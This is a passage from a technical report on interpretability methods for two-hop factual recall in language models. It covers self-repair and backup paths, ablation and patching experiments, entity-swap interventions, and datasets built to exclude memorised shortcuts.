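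The logit lens could still have missed the director, because it may detect a single-word antonym more easily than a person's full name. Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore repeated the analysis with a form of Patchscopes and obtained similar results. They acknowledge that a model may not use a signal that can be decoded from it, and they report an intervention that supports their findings. This evidence for a direct route is stronger than the argument from order, because it does not depend on knowing which entity the network computed first.

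## Backup paths: causes that score near zero

A model may have both a route from Imagine to Yoko Ono through John Lennon and a direct one, so removing either route may not change the answer. The same can happen within a single route when several attention heads or layers can do the same job. Researchers use the term self-repair when later components make up for one that an experimenter has removed. Self-repair makes a score near zero ambiguous, because the component may have had no role or something else may have made up for its loss.

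### Three ways an answer can survive

Three hypothetical networks each give "Yoko Ono" a lead of 6 logits over the next candidate. In each, a bridge head reads the John Lennon signal and helps promote the answer.

- **Both routes active:** A shortcut head carries the direct link from the song to Yoko Ono. A later neuron reads both heads and adds 6 logits if at least one signal is present.
- **Dormant backup:** The bridge head adds 6 logits itself. A backup head adds nothing while the bridge head works, and 6 logits when it is missing.
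- **Relaxed suppression:** The bridge head adds 10 logits, a later neuron subtracts 70% of whatever the bridge head adds, and the rest of the network adds 3.

| Measure | Both routes active | Dormant backup | Relaxed suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution to the bridge head | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Direct logit attribution to the shortcut head, backup head or suppressing neuron | 0 | 0 | −7 |
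| Change in the lead on removing the bridge head | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Change in the lead on removing the shortcut head, backup head or suppressing neuron | 0 | 0 | +7 |

When both routes are active, direct logit attribution gives all the credit to the later neuron. In the network with a dormant backup, it correctly credits the bridge head but does not detect the backup. In the network with suppression, it credits the bridge head with more than the whole lead. Removal is more useful there because it measures the head's net contribution, which is 3 logits, since the head adds 10 and causes the loss of 7. Nothing has repaired the network, although the small fall looks like repair to someone who expected a loss of 10.

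Attention knockout blocks a connection between positions, not a single head. If the shortcut or backup head also reads from "Imagine" in the blocked layers, knockout removes both routes and the lead falls by 6. If that head reads from another position or in later layers, the lead doesn't change. With suppression, the lead falls by 3 if the other 3 logits come from elsewhere. Yang, Sun and colleagues offered redundancy as the explanation for the weak effect of blocking a relation's position.

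### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) ran into this problem while mapping how GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", three "name mover" heads copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all three heads with averages from sentences containing three unrelated names, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%.

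They then searched for the heads that now had the largest direct effect on the output, and called the top eight backup name movers. Four of these closely resembled the original name movers, while the others behaved differently. For example, two attended equally to both names and copied both. The circuit also contained two heads that lowered the logit of the name they attended to, so relaxed suppression could also occur. Wang and colleagues suspected that backups arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

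McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. Their study is closer to the subject of this report because it tested factual recall, using 1,209 prompts from CounterFact. They replaced one layer's output at the last position with outputs from other prompts and measured how the direct contribution of every later layer changed.

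In one example, removing attention layer 18 led attention layer 20 to contribute more, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Late MLPs that had been lowering the logit of the most likely word also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a layer that directly adds 2 logits would lower the word's logit by only 0.6. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the MLPs lowering the logit less.

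Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several families of models as they processed ordinary text. The models showed self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between words. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the correct word's logit rose after the removal.

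Some of this came from the normalisation before the output matrix, which divides the final vector by its size. Suppose the answer's logit is 15 and a head supplies 0.5 of it. If removing the head makes the vector slightly smaller, so that normalisation multiplies everything by 1.02, the new logit is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though the other components add the same amounts as before. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, a figure they consider rough. They also observed the "backup" name movers copying names in other kinds of text, so these heads do more than compensate for removed heads.

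### Was the backup already active?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair usually releases an influence that was already present. They had four models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried 53% to 57% of the preference for the correct verdict. They varied this signal in steps instead of deleting it, and measured the contribution of later components at each step.

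Ahmad and colleagues found that later components' contributions changed roughly linearly with the strength of the true-or-false signal, following E = own + γλ. Here E is the component's contribution, λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed, and "own" and γ are constants for that component. A component that switches on only after damage should instead contribute a constant amount until the signal becomes weak enough, and then more. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those had a negative slope, so they contributed more as the signal weakened. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the indirect-object circuit also followed a roughly straight line, all with negative slopes.

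However, a component with a negative slope can be either a suppressor or a backup, and only a backup supplies another route to the answer. A component with own = 0 and γ = −0.7 contributes −0.7 in the intact model and 0 when the signal is gone, so it is a suppressor. One with own = 1.2 and γ = −0.6 contributes 0.6 in the intact model and 1.2 when the signal is gone, so it is a backup that was already making half its full contribution.

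*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three name movers in GPT-2 Small raised the direct contribution of the eight documented backup heads from 0.57 to 1.68 logits. As a group, the backups were therefore already contributing to the answer before the removal, rather than lying dormant or suppressing it. It is unclear how far the straight-line result extends beyond this circuit and the true-or-false task, because Ahmad and colleagues chose most of their components for promoting or suppressing words related to truth and falsehood.

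### Several paths to the same fact

These studies mainly looked for compensation in what components add to the output. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for redundancy at an earlier stage, where the model processes the entity named in the prompt. They used 2,000 CounterFact prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, all of which the model completed correctly with a single token. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they searched for a set of layers that was enough to produce "German":

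1. Copy Merkel's vector from one layer into all later layers at her position. Find the earliest layer from which the model still answers "German".
2. Run a matching prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates, and record the vectors at his position.
3. Feed Merkel's initial embedding straight into a later layer, and fill the skipped layers with Gates's vectors. Choose the latest layer, up to the limit from step 1, for which the answer is still "German".
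4. Start again from that layer's output and make the next jump as long as possible. Stop when Merkel's vector needs no further processing.

In the paper's illustration, the path goes from the embedding to layer 4 and then to layer 8. To find an alternative path, Hochman and colleagues repeated the search without the limit from step 1. They found a different path for 80.1% of prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen.

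| Measure | Llama, first path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, first path | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps, including the embedding | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Average layer at which the path ends | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Average skip, in layers | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Cases where the final vector alone, supplied to later layers, did not produce the answer | 44.5% | 76.6% | 56.1% | 76.9% |

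The last row means that the model often needs both a finished vector at the entity's position and other positions that read from it at intermediate layers. Hochman and colleagues also joined the beginning of the first path to the end of the alternative. At least one such hybrid worked for 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen, so some facts have more than two working paths.

The paths are functionally equivalent in that they produce the same word, though they may give it different probabilities. Two paths can also share layers. The search makes the longest jump available at each step and does not try every combination, so it probably misses many paths.

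Hochman and colleagues leave open a more serious uncertainty, whether the model uses the alternative paths in ordinary runs. The location of these paths also depends on the intervention. When they filled the skipped layers with Merkel's own earlier vector instead of Gates's, the alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 in Llama and 20.87 in Qwen. The experiment is good evidence that different sets of layers can retrieve the same fact, but weaker evidence that one set takes over when another fails.

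### From one attribute to two hops

These results concern the retrieval of a single attribute, such as Merkel's mother tongue. They apply most directly to the first hop of a two-hop question, where the model has to retrieve John Lennon at the position of "Imagine". If two sets of layers can do this, disabling a layer that belongs to only one of them may leave the John Lennon signal intact. The answer would then stay the same, but this would not be evidence against John Lennon's role, because both sets of layers retrieve him. Redundancy within the first hop differs from a shortcut, which produces the answer without retrieving him.

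The second hop is harder to predict. Hochman and colleagues started each path from the embedding of an entity in the prompt, so the path could use every layer. But the prompt doesn't name John Lennon, so he has no token position of his own, and the network can start looking up his spouse only after some layer has produced his representation.

A backup for the first hop may also finish too late for the second. The alternative paths in Llama 3.1 8B ended at layer 14 on average, about where Biran and colleagues could already decode the final answer in LLaMA 3 8B. If the network identified John Lennon as the performer at layer 14 instead of layer 5, it could still output his name, but might have too few layers left to retrieve his spouse. Back-patching results in the LLaMA models give this some support, because corrections were more frequent at the last position than at the subject. Biran and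 colleagues take this as a sign that the second hop may fail more often than the first. Disabling an early layer could therefore make "Yoko Ono" less likely even if a backup had preserved the bridge entity.

Redundancy also multiplies across hops. If each hop has two paths, there are four routes through John Lennon, and a shortcut makes five. If any one of the five is enough to produce the answer, disabling them one at a time shows no effect, even though four of them use the bridge entity. Removing the John Lennon signal disables those four together and leaves only the shortcut.

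### Removing components together

The obvious remedy is to remove several components at once. On the prompts that Gong, Lu and colleagues used, removing the three name movers lowered the correct name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Removing them together with the eight backups lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects.

The difficulty is knowing which components to combine. The number of possible sets grows very quickly:

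| Components | Pairs | Sets of three | All non-empty sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,575 |
| 144 (heads in GPT-2 Small) | 10,296 | 487,344 | about 2 × 10^43 |
| 756 (heads and MLPs in GPT-2 Large) | 285,390 | 71,728,020 | about 4 × 10^227 |

Gong, Lu and colleagues avoid most of this computation by having the researcher first choose a primary set of heads, such as the name movers. They measure every other head's effect with the primary set present and again with it removed, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This takes roughly two runs per head. The ranking placed a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best attribution method applied to the intact model and 58% for EAP-IG. The comparison favours their method somewhat, because Wang and colleagues had also identified the backups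 by examining the network after removing the name movers.

Large removals can do damage for unrelated reasons, so Gong, Lu and colleagues also tried removing 16 other sets of three heads with similar effects on the output. With these sets, the method ranked a documented backup above another head only 40% of the time, which suggests that the ranking depends on the loss of the name movers in particular. On a wider range of mechanisms, the method's scores agreed only weakly with measured repair (average rank agreement of 0.12). A researcher using it for two-hop questions would also need to know beforehand which heads carry the bridge entity.

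### Sufficient sets and Shapley values

Another approach is to search for minimal sufficient sets, which produce the answer on their own but stop doing so if any member is removed. A complete search correctly identifies each of the four small models. In the either-route model, it finds one set containing the bridge signal B and another containing the direct signal S. A search that stops after the first set might return only S, which would make the model look like the by-product model. Wang and colleagues' completeness test checks for this kind of omission by removing the same components from a proposed circuit and the full network, then comparing the two. Random removals suggested that their own circuit was nearly complete, but a targeted search found sets of components whose removal made the circuit and the network differ by 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original logit difference.

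To compute Shapley values, a researcher removes the components one by one, records the fall in the answer's score at each removal, and averages each component's falls over all possible orders of removal. In the either-route model, removing B first has no effect and removing it second lowers A by 1, so its Shapley value is 0.5. Ten components can be removed in 3,628,800 orders. Researchers can sample orders instead, but 1,000 orders of GPT-2 Large's 756 components would take 756,000 runs per question.

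A Shapley value of 0.5 leaves the same ambiguity as integrated gradients, because B also has this value in the shared model. An interaction score resolves the ambiguity. It is the fall from removing both signals minus the sum of the falls from removing each alone.

| Model | Minimal sufficient sets | Shapley value of B | Interaction of B and S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | {B} | 1 | 0 |
| By-product | {S} | 0 | 0 |
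| Either route suffices | {B}, {S} | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shared | {B, S} | 0.5 | 0 |

### Holding later components fixed

An experimenter can also prevent compensation by fixing other components at their values from the intact run. This needs only one or two runs per test, but whether it helps depends on why the answer survived. In the table, "other component" means the shortcut head, the backup head or the suppressing neuron, depending on the network.

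| Operation | Both routes active | Dormant backup | Relaxed suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the bridge head | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Remove it and hold the other component fixed | 0 | −6 | −10 |
| Remove both components | −6 | −6 | −3 |

In the network with a dormant backup, removing the bridge head alone leaves the lead unchanged because the backup head replaces the missing 6 logits. Holding the backup head at its original value of zero reveals what the bridge head contributed. Holding components at their original values doesn't help when both routes are active, because the shortcut signal was already present and is still enough. With suppression, this method exaggerates the bridge head's role, because the neuron keeps subtracting 7 logits to cancel a signal that is no longer there. Fixing every later component would also block the ordinary route by which a bridge signal acts through later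 MLPs.

Gong, Lu and colleagues used the more selective version to check their ranking. After removing the name movers, they held the eight highest-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model, and the correct name lost another 0.90 logits. It lost 0.57 when they held the documented backups instead, and an average of 0.27 with random heads, though the random results varied widely. The heads' response to the removal was therefore helping to preserve the answer. Rushing and Nanda also suggest holding the normalisation constant, which removes one source of apparent repair without disabling any component.

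### Dependence and production

McGrath and colleagues end by asking whether responsibility belongs to the layer that acts in the intact network or to the components that compensate after its removal. The dormant-backup network shows why this question has no single answer. The bridge head supplies all 6 logits of the lead, so it produced the network's output. But the lead stays at 6 without that head, so the output required only that at least one of the two heads be available.

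When both routes are active, even the question of which one produced the effect has no unique answer, because the later neuron receives two signals and either would have been enough. Shapley values split the credit equally between the two signals, but that split is a convention and doesn't measure which signal produced the effect.

McGrath and colleagues suggest using the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's work on actual causality for such cases. One of his definitions lets an analyst hold other variables at the values they actually had. With the backup head held at its actual value of zero, removing the bridge head lowers the lead by 6, so the bridge head counts as a cause. The backup head does not count as one, because removing it while the bridge head keeps its actual value changes nothing. When both routes are active, neither head passes this test alone, and only the two together count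 as a cause.

An engineer who wants a model to forget that Yoko Ono was John Lennon's spouse needs to know every route that can produce the answer, since any that remains could still produce it, while someone explaining a particular output needs to know which route produced it. The distinction also matters in knowledge editing. If an edit replaces John Lennon with Paul McCartney, the bridge head still receives a signal, so the backup may stay inactive. The model could then name McCartney's spouse, even though removing the bridge head had left the answer "Yoko Ono" unchanged.

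## Replacing the bridge entity to test its role

When a network is asked for the spouse of the performer of Imagine, a researcher can replace its internal representation of John Lennon with that of another performer. If the network uses this representation to look up the spouse, its output should change from "Yoko Ono" to the name of the new performer's spouse. Editing the network's weights can similarly change which performer it associates with Imagine, but the replacement applies only to a single run.

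Bruce Springsteen, for example, performed Born to Run and is married to Patti Scialfa. Activation patching with Springsteen as the substitute works like this:

1. Run a donor prompt that leads the network to represent Springsteen, such as "The birthplace of the performer of Born to Run is". Record the vector at the last token of the song title after a chosen layer.
2. Run "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and put the recorded vector in the same layer at the last token of "Imagine".
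3. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the scores of "Yoko Ono" and "Patti Scialfa" with those from the intact run.

Lindsey and colleagues ran a test of this type when they swapped Texas for California, though they replaced features instead of a whole vector.

### What a predicted answer adds

Rescaled attention weights, an unusual internal vector or a lost cue about the prompt's language can all make the network less likely to output "Yoko Ono", but few such disturbances would make it output "Patti Scialfa". If damage made the network output the name of one of 100 other musicians' spouses at random, it would produce the predicted name an average of 0.5 times in 50 questions. Even 10 matches would therefore be very hard to explain as damage.

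Replacing the bridge signal can also distinguish between models that removing it cannot. Suppose each name has its own score, calculated with the same equation as before. If the experimenter replaces only the bridge signal, the direct route still starts from Imagine and supports "Yoko Ono".

| Model | Ono, after removing Lennon | Ono, after replacing Lennon | Scialfa, after replacing Lennon |
|---|---|---|---|
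| Chain | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| By-product | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Either route suffices | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing Lennon gives the same result in the by-product and either-route models. Replacing him with Springsteen distinguishes them, because in the either-route model Springsteen's signal is enough to support "Patti Scialfa". The experimenter has to record both names' scores, because in the last two models they tie and small differences determine which name the network outputs. An unchanged output therefore would not show that the bridge entity had no role.

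The table applies only if the experimenter has isolated the bridge signal, which the three steps above do not do. The vector at "Born to Run" encodes the song title as well as the performer, and the title may have its own link to Patti Scialfa. Replacing the whole vector therefore replaces both signals, and all four models switch completely to "Patti Scialfa". The experimenter can avoid this by taking the vector from a prompt that names Springsteen but no song, or by replacing only the directions that encode the performer.

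The test also needs controls. Inserting a random performer should produce that performer's spouse. If "Patti Scialfa" appears whichever performer is inserted, the result is weak evidence about Springsteen's role. Inserting Springsteen's vector at another position, such as "The", tests whether the effect depends on using the position where the network normally reads the performer.

Another possibility is that the inserted vector already contains the new answer, Springsteen's spouse. To control for this, the donor prompt asks for a birthplace instead. If the vector simply transferred the donor prompt's answer, the network would output "Long Branch", the town where Springsteen was born. This control is incomplete, because early layers may add his spouse to the vector along with many other facts about him, whatever the prompt asks.

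### Testing the two hops separately

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested whether models recall the bridge entity and whether stronger recall changes the output, but they did not replace the entity. Their dataset, TwoHopFact, has 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, built from Wikidata. For example, in the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula. They tested LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

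The first-hop test applies the logit lens at the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and takes the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". It then changes the song to "Thriller", or the relation to "a plagiarist of", and counts how often the original wording gives the higher log probability. This would happen 50% of the time if the changes had no systematic effect.

For the second hop, they compared the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt with its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If P₂ and P₁ are the two probability distributions over the next token, the consistency score is

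C = −½ H(P₂, P₁) − ½ H(P₁, P₂),

where H is the cross-entropy, which is larger when the distributions differ more. This score does not require the model to know who Stevie Wonder's mother is, since it can give the same wrong answer to both prompts. They then considered a small change to the vector x at the end of the description:

x(α) = x + α ∇R(x).

R is the recall score from the first test, so this change moves the vector in the direction that raises recall of Stevie Wonder fastest. A question counts as evidence for the second hop if C increases as α rises from 0. In a randomly initialised model, about 50% of questions met this criterion, as expected.

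The table shows the rate at the best layer for each measure.

| Measure | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall is higher than with another song | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| Recall is higher than with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| Raising recall raises consistency | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |
| Both hops, comparing songs | 46% | – | – | 25% |
| Both hops, comparing relations | 38% | – | 43% | 25% |

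The evidence for the first hop becomes stronger with model size, but the evidence for the second does not. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues suggest that this may explain why larger models improve more at recalling single facts than at combining them. However, the second-hop measure counts only the direction of a change, so it would show no improvement if the 70B model used the bridge entity much more strongly than the 7B model but on the same share of questions.

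The 7B model's first-hop peak of 71% is in the last layer. No later layer can read the vector there, so recall at that layer cannot influence the answer. The peak may just mean that "Stevie" is a likely next word after "the singer of 'Superstition'". The bridge entity could still mediate the answer in earlier layers.

If the two hops succeeded independently on 71% and 64% of questions, both would succeed on about 45%, close to the combined figure of 46%. The chance level would be 25% only if each hop succeeded half the time. For relations, the same calculation gives 40%, compared with 38% observed. The comparison is rough because the best layers differ between measures, but it gives no sign that questions with better recall are the ones where recall matters.

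Results were much stronger for some types of question. In the 70B model, 12 of the 52 types passed the researchers' threshold for strong evidence of both hops when they compared songs or other subjects. That threshold was 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8). Their summary gives the figure as more than 80%, but that was the threshold for a single hop. Questions about the national anthem of the country led by a named president exceeded 64% in all three models.

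Slightly increasing recall of Stevie Wonder is also a less specific test than replacing him with another entity. The comparison prompt names him, so its predictions may favour words associated with him in general. Moving the vector in the two-hop run towards him could therefore make the two prompts' predictions more alike even if the model doesn't look up his mother. The same explanation would be possible if the vector were moved towards Michael Jackson and the output became more like the predictions for "The mother of Michael Jackson is", but a clear switch to the name of Jackson's mother would count against it.

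### Suppressing the bridge entity in GPT-J

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, intervened on the bridge entity more directly, to explain a failure of knowledge editing. A model edited to make Hartford the capital of Spain answers "Hartford" when asked for Spain's capital, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship.

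In GPT-J, the logit lens showed that on two-hop questions the bridge entity was strongest at the last position in layers 15 to 17, and the answer in layers 21 to 24. When the prompt named the bridge entity, there was no comparable peak before the answer. An operation like logit ablation was then used to reduce the bridge entity's logits at the last position to a minimum. Doing this in layers 17 to 19 clearly lowered the probability of the answer. Suppressing a random unrelated word had no significant effect in any layer.

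This suggests that the model uses the bridge entity after it appears and before the answer becomes strong. But the method has the same weakness as logit ablation, because a vector that scores lower for "Spain" will probably score lower for "Madrid" too. The random word controls well for general damage but poorly for this overlap, since an unrelated word has little in common with "Madrid". Suppressing "Barcelona" would be a harder test. The layer range does not rule out this explanation either, because the operation changes the vector most where the bridge entity is strongest, so overlap would also do the most damage around those layers.

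Zhang and colleagues made the same change to the output of individual MLPs and reported an effect in layers 17 to 21. They concluded that the model retrieves the answer from deeper MLPs when it uses the bridge entity than when it uses a subject named in the prompt. However, they calculated the answer's probability directly from the changed MLP output. No part of the network acts between the change and the measurement, so the result cannot show retrieval. Lowering only the score of "Spain" would have slightly raised the probability of "Madrid" through the softmax, so the reported fall must come from overlap between the model's representations of the two words.

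Even the better of these two experiments measures only a fall in probability. If Spain had been replaced with Italy at the last position and the model had then produced "Rome", the overlap between "Spain" and "Madrid" would not have explained the result.

### Swapping entities along word directions

Isolating a bridge entity requires finding the directions that encode it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues, uses the Jacobian lens. For each layer, this method calculates how small changes in the layer's vectors affect the final vectors, then averages the result over many prompts and positions to give a matrix J. If u_w is the output direction for the word w, then Jᵀu_w is the direction in that layer that raises the word's final score fastest, on average and ignoring the final normalisation.

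To swap two entities, the experimenter measures how strongly the current vector points in each entity's direction and exchanges the two values. If the vector has a value of 5 for "Canada" and 0.2 for "Australia", it has 0.2 for "Canada" and 5 for "Australia" after the swap, and the rest of the vector is unchanged. According to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026), Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping intermediate entities this way redirected the answers to two-hop questions and, in separate experiments, changed the answers about several attributes of the same entity.

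Huang and Wang also describe how Zahedi and colleagues (2026) compared positions in two-hop questions about capitals. The bridge entity, a state or country, could be decoded at both the city name and the end of the prompt, but swapping it at the city name redirected the answer more often. A read-out alone would not have distinguished the two positions, whereas the swap shows that the network depends more on the city name position. This does not show that the signal at the end is a by-product, because a swap there may come too late to affect a lookup that has already begun.

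Huang and Wang extended the method to questions about images, using Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes both pictures and text. They showed it a national flag and asked for the country's capital. The flag takes the place of the subject, the country is the bridge entity and the capital is the answer. (They call this a one-hop question because they count only the step after the country.)

Swapping the words "Canada" and "Australia" changed the model's answer to the question of which country the flag represents. But when they asked for the capital, it still said "Ottawa". They therefore represented each country by a set of directions, chosen one at a time to reconstruct what distinguishes the internal state for that country from the states for others. For Canada, the set included "Canadian" and "maple". If P is the projection onto the directions for both countries, the new state is

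h′ = h_Canada − P h_Canada + P h_Australia.

With 25 directions per country, the model answered "Canberra". Across the flags, even five directions chosen this way redirected nearly every capital answer, while about eight alternative names and spellings redirected fewer than half. Replacing a single word therefore failed to change "Ottawa" because the replacement was incomplete, so it would have been wrong to treat that failure as evidence against the country's role.

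### Longer chains and unnecessary signals

Huang and Wang then tested 40 eligible cases with two bridge entities. One question asked for the administrative division containing the capital of the flag's country. When they replaced Canada with Greece, the answer changed from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". The other questions also used the capital as an intermediate step, and asked about rivers, airport codes, railway stations, national legislatures and the opening years of metro systems.

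Replacing the country alone could redirect the final answer, and 25 directions worked better than alternative names. Replacing the capital as well raised the success rate for every set of directions. Replacing the entire internal state made the model give the target answer in all 40 cases. This confirms that the model could produce each answer, but provides little evidence about the bridge entities, because the entire state includes the answer itself.

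In one failed case, Huang and Wang replaced Denmark with Jamaica, and the model's answer to a question about the capital's airport changed from "CPH" to "SIN" instead of "KIN", the correct code for Kingston. Measuring only the loss of "CPH" would have counted this as a success, even though the intervention disrupted the original answer without leading the model through the new chain.

They also tested necessity and sufficiency on the capital questions, using a plain grey image for comparison. To test necessity, they replaced the country component in the flag run with the one from the grey run. To test sufficiency, they inserted the flag's component into the grey run. With 35 directions, the insertion recovered about 85% of the answers, but only 15% of questions passed both tests. In another 70%, inserting the component produced the capital, but replacing it in the flag run did not destroy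 the answer.

A backup path could explain this pattern, as could a removal that left some of the country's representation in place. The replacement experiments make the second explanation more plausible, because they showed that the old answer can survive when the replacement misses a few directions. Removal gave even lower necessity rates in larger models in all three families that Huang and Wang tested, so a researcher who relied on removal alone would be more likely to conclude that the country did not matter as models got larger.

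### Questions with fewer possible shortcuts

The choice of questions can also provide evidence about the route a model takes to an answer. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* tries to exclude every question for which a model could have memorised the link between subject and answer. A typical question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year an actor was born. The researchers searched about 4.8 billion documents from public training collections and kept a question only if no document mentioned both its subject and its answer. The resulting dataset, SOCRATES, has 7,232 questions.

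The documents stand in for training data that most companies do not publish, so some shortcuts may remain. The researchers also excluded questions that a model could answer when either the subject or the description of the bridge entity was missing. They excluded answers that wrote out the intermediate step as well. They then calculated what they call latent composability, which is how often each of 41 models answered the full question correctly, given that it knew both separate facts.

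| Type of bridge entity | Questions in the dataset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All, including cities and universities | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall rates are low mainly because 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge entity. When the bridge entity was a country, these 2024 models usually combined the facts. GPT-4o succeeded on 92.8% of all questions when it could write out its reasoning, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the failures with years. The researchers suspect that models learn facts about countries together more often during training.

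A comparison set with nearly the same mix of question types but no protection against shortcuts gave rates about three times as high on average. In Compositional Celebrities, an earlier two-hop dataset, for 85% of the questions the subject and answer appeared together in at least one document of a single public collection.

The researchers had OLMo 7B's complete training data and could track the model during training. For 110 questions, the model recalled both facts at some point and did not seem to be guessing. It answered 13 of these questions correctly at some stage, and in 12 of those cases it learned the separate facts before it could answer the combined question. This order is expected of a model that composes facts, and the researchers could use the training data to rule out that the subject and answer had appeared together in a training sequence.

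A correct answer to such a question is good evidence for composition even without looking inside the network, but it does not establish the exact form of the bridge entity. A university's name could activate a loose association with Chilean topics, which might be enough to suggest Chile's anthem without a distinct representation of Chile. The study excluded names that obviously reveal the country, but weaker clues are hard to remove.

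Using Patchscopes on Mistral 7B, the researchers decoded bridge entities more often when the entities were countries than years. They did not report knockout or attribution scores, but SOCRATES would be a useful test for both. If a measure gave bridge countries such as Chile no role in most of the country questions that a model answered correctly, the measure would be the more likely source of the error.

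### Models trained on invented facts

Researchers who train a model on invented facts know exactly which combinations it has seen. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) used such data to study grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. They linked this change to a circuit that resolves the first hop in lower layers and the second in upper layers.

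*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* uses the same method. Its data contain 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 single facts, and each two-hop question consists of three tokens, a subject and two relations. The researchers trained an eight-layer model on all the single facts but built two-hop training questions from only 95% of them, so the other 5% appeared in training only as single facts.

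Early in training, the model answered the two-hop training questions correctly but failed on new ones. The logit lens showed the answer becoming likely before the bridge entity had clearly formed, which suggests memorisation. Later in training, the model answered new questions correctly, and the bridge entity appeared by layer 5 at the position of the first relation. The model therefore seems to have moved from a shortcut to latent two-hop reasoning.

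To test this, the researchers replaced the vector at that position with one for the same bridge entity, taken from a different fact. In the running example, they replaced "John Lennon, reached through Imagine" with "John Lennon, reached through Jealous Guy". They also replaced the second relation's vector with one from a question that had a different answer, so that the position could not already contain the correct answer. The network should still answer correctly if it needs only the bridge entity, but not if it relies on a memorised link from the original subject, because the replacement removes the information that link depends on.

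Early in training, the replacement usually changed the network's answer. As training went on, the answer stayed the same more often, first with vectors from facts that had appeared in combinations and later with vectors from the remaining 5%. Each increase roughly coincided with an improvement on the corresponding type of new question. Inserting random noise instead destroyed performance, so the network was not ignoring the position.

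The vectors from the remaining 5% of facts are the strongest evidence. Those facts never appeared in a two-hop training question, so their vectors could not contain a memorised link from the subject to the final answer. When the model still answered correctly, it must have combined the inserted entity with the second relation. Replacing the entity with a different one would also have tested whether the answer changed as predicted, but this experiment already rules out the most obvious shortcut.

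The researchers also ran attention knockout, so this is the only one of these studies that compares the measure with a fairly well understood mechanism. They blocked attention from the second relation to the first in windows of three layers. Blocking the lower layers had almost no effect on two-hop questions, while blocking layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy to nearly zero. The pattern was reversed for single facts, where they blocked attention from the relation to the subject. These results match the other evidence that the model forms the bridge entity by layer 5 and uses it afterwards.

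This agreement is encouraging, but it is more about when information moves than what information moves. As with Biran and colleagues' prompts, some information has to cross the blocked connection whichever route the model uses. Comparing the early and late versions of this network could show whether the layer profile distinguishes the two routes, but the study reports no knockout results for the memorisation stage. It also does not test attribution scores.

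### When the replacement itself misleads

An inserted vector may carry the answer even when the experimenter has tried to exclude it. Huang and Wang removed the answer's own tokens from the directions they could choose, but directions for related words can overlap. Suppose "Australia" has the direction (1, 0), "Canberra" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the state late in the donor run is their sum, (1.6, 0.8). Copying only the state's component along "Australia" transfers (1.6, 0), which raises the score of "Canberra" by 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96. Of this, 0.36 comes from the Canberra signal in the donor run, although "Canberra" was not among the chosen directions.

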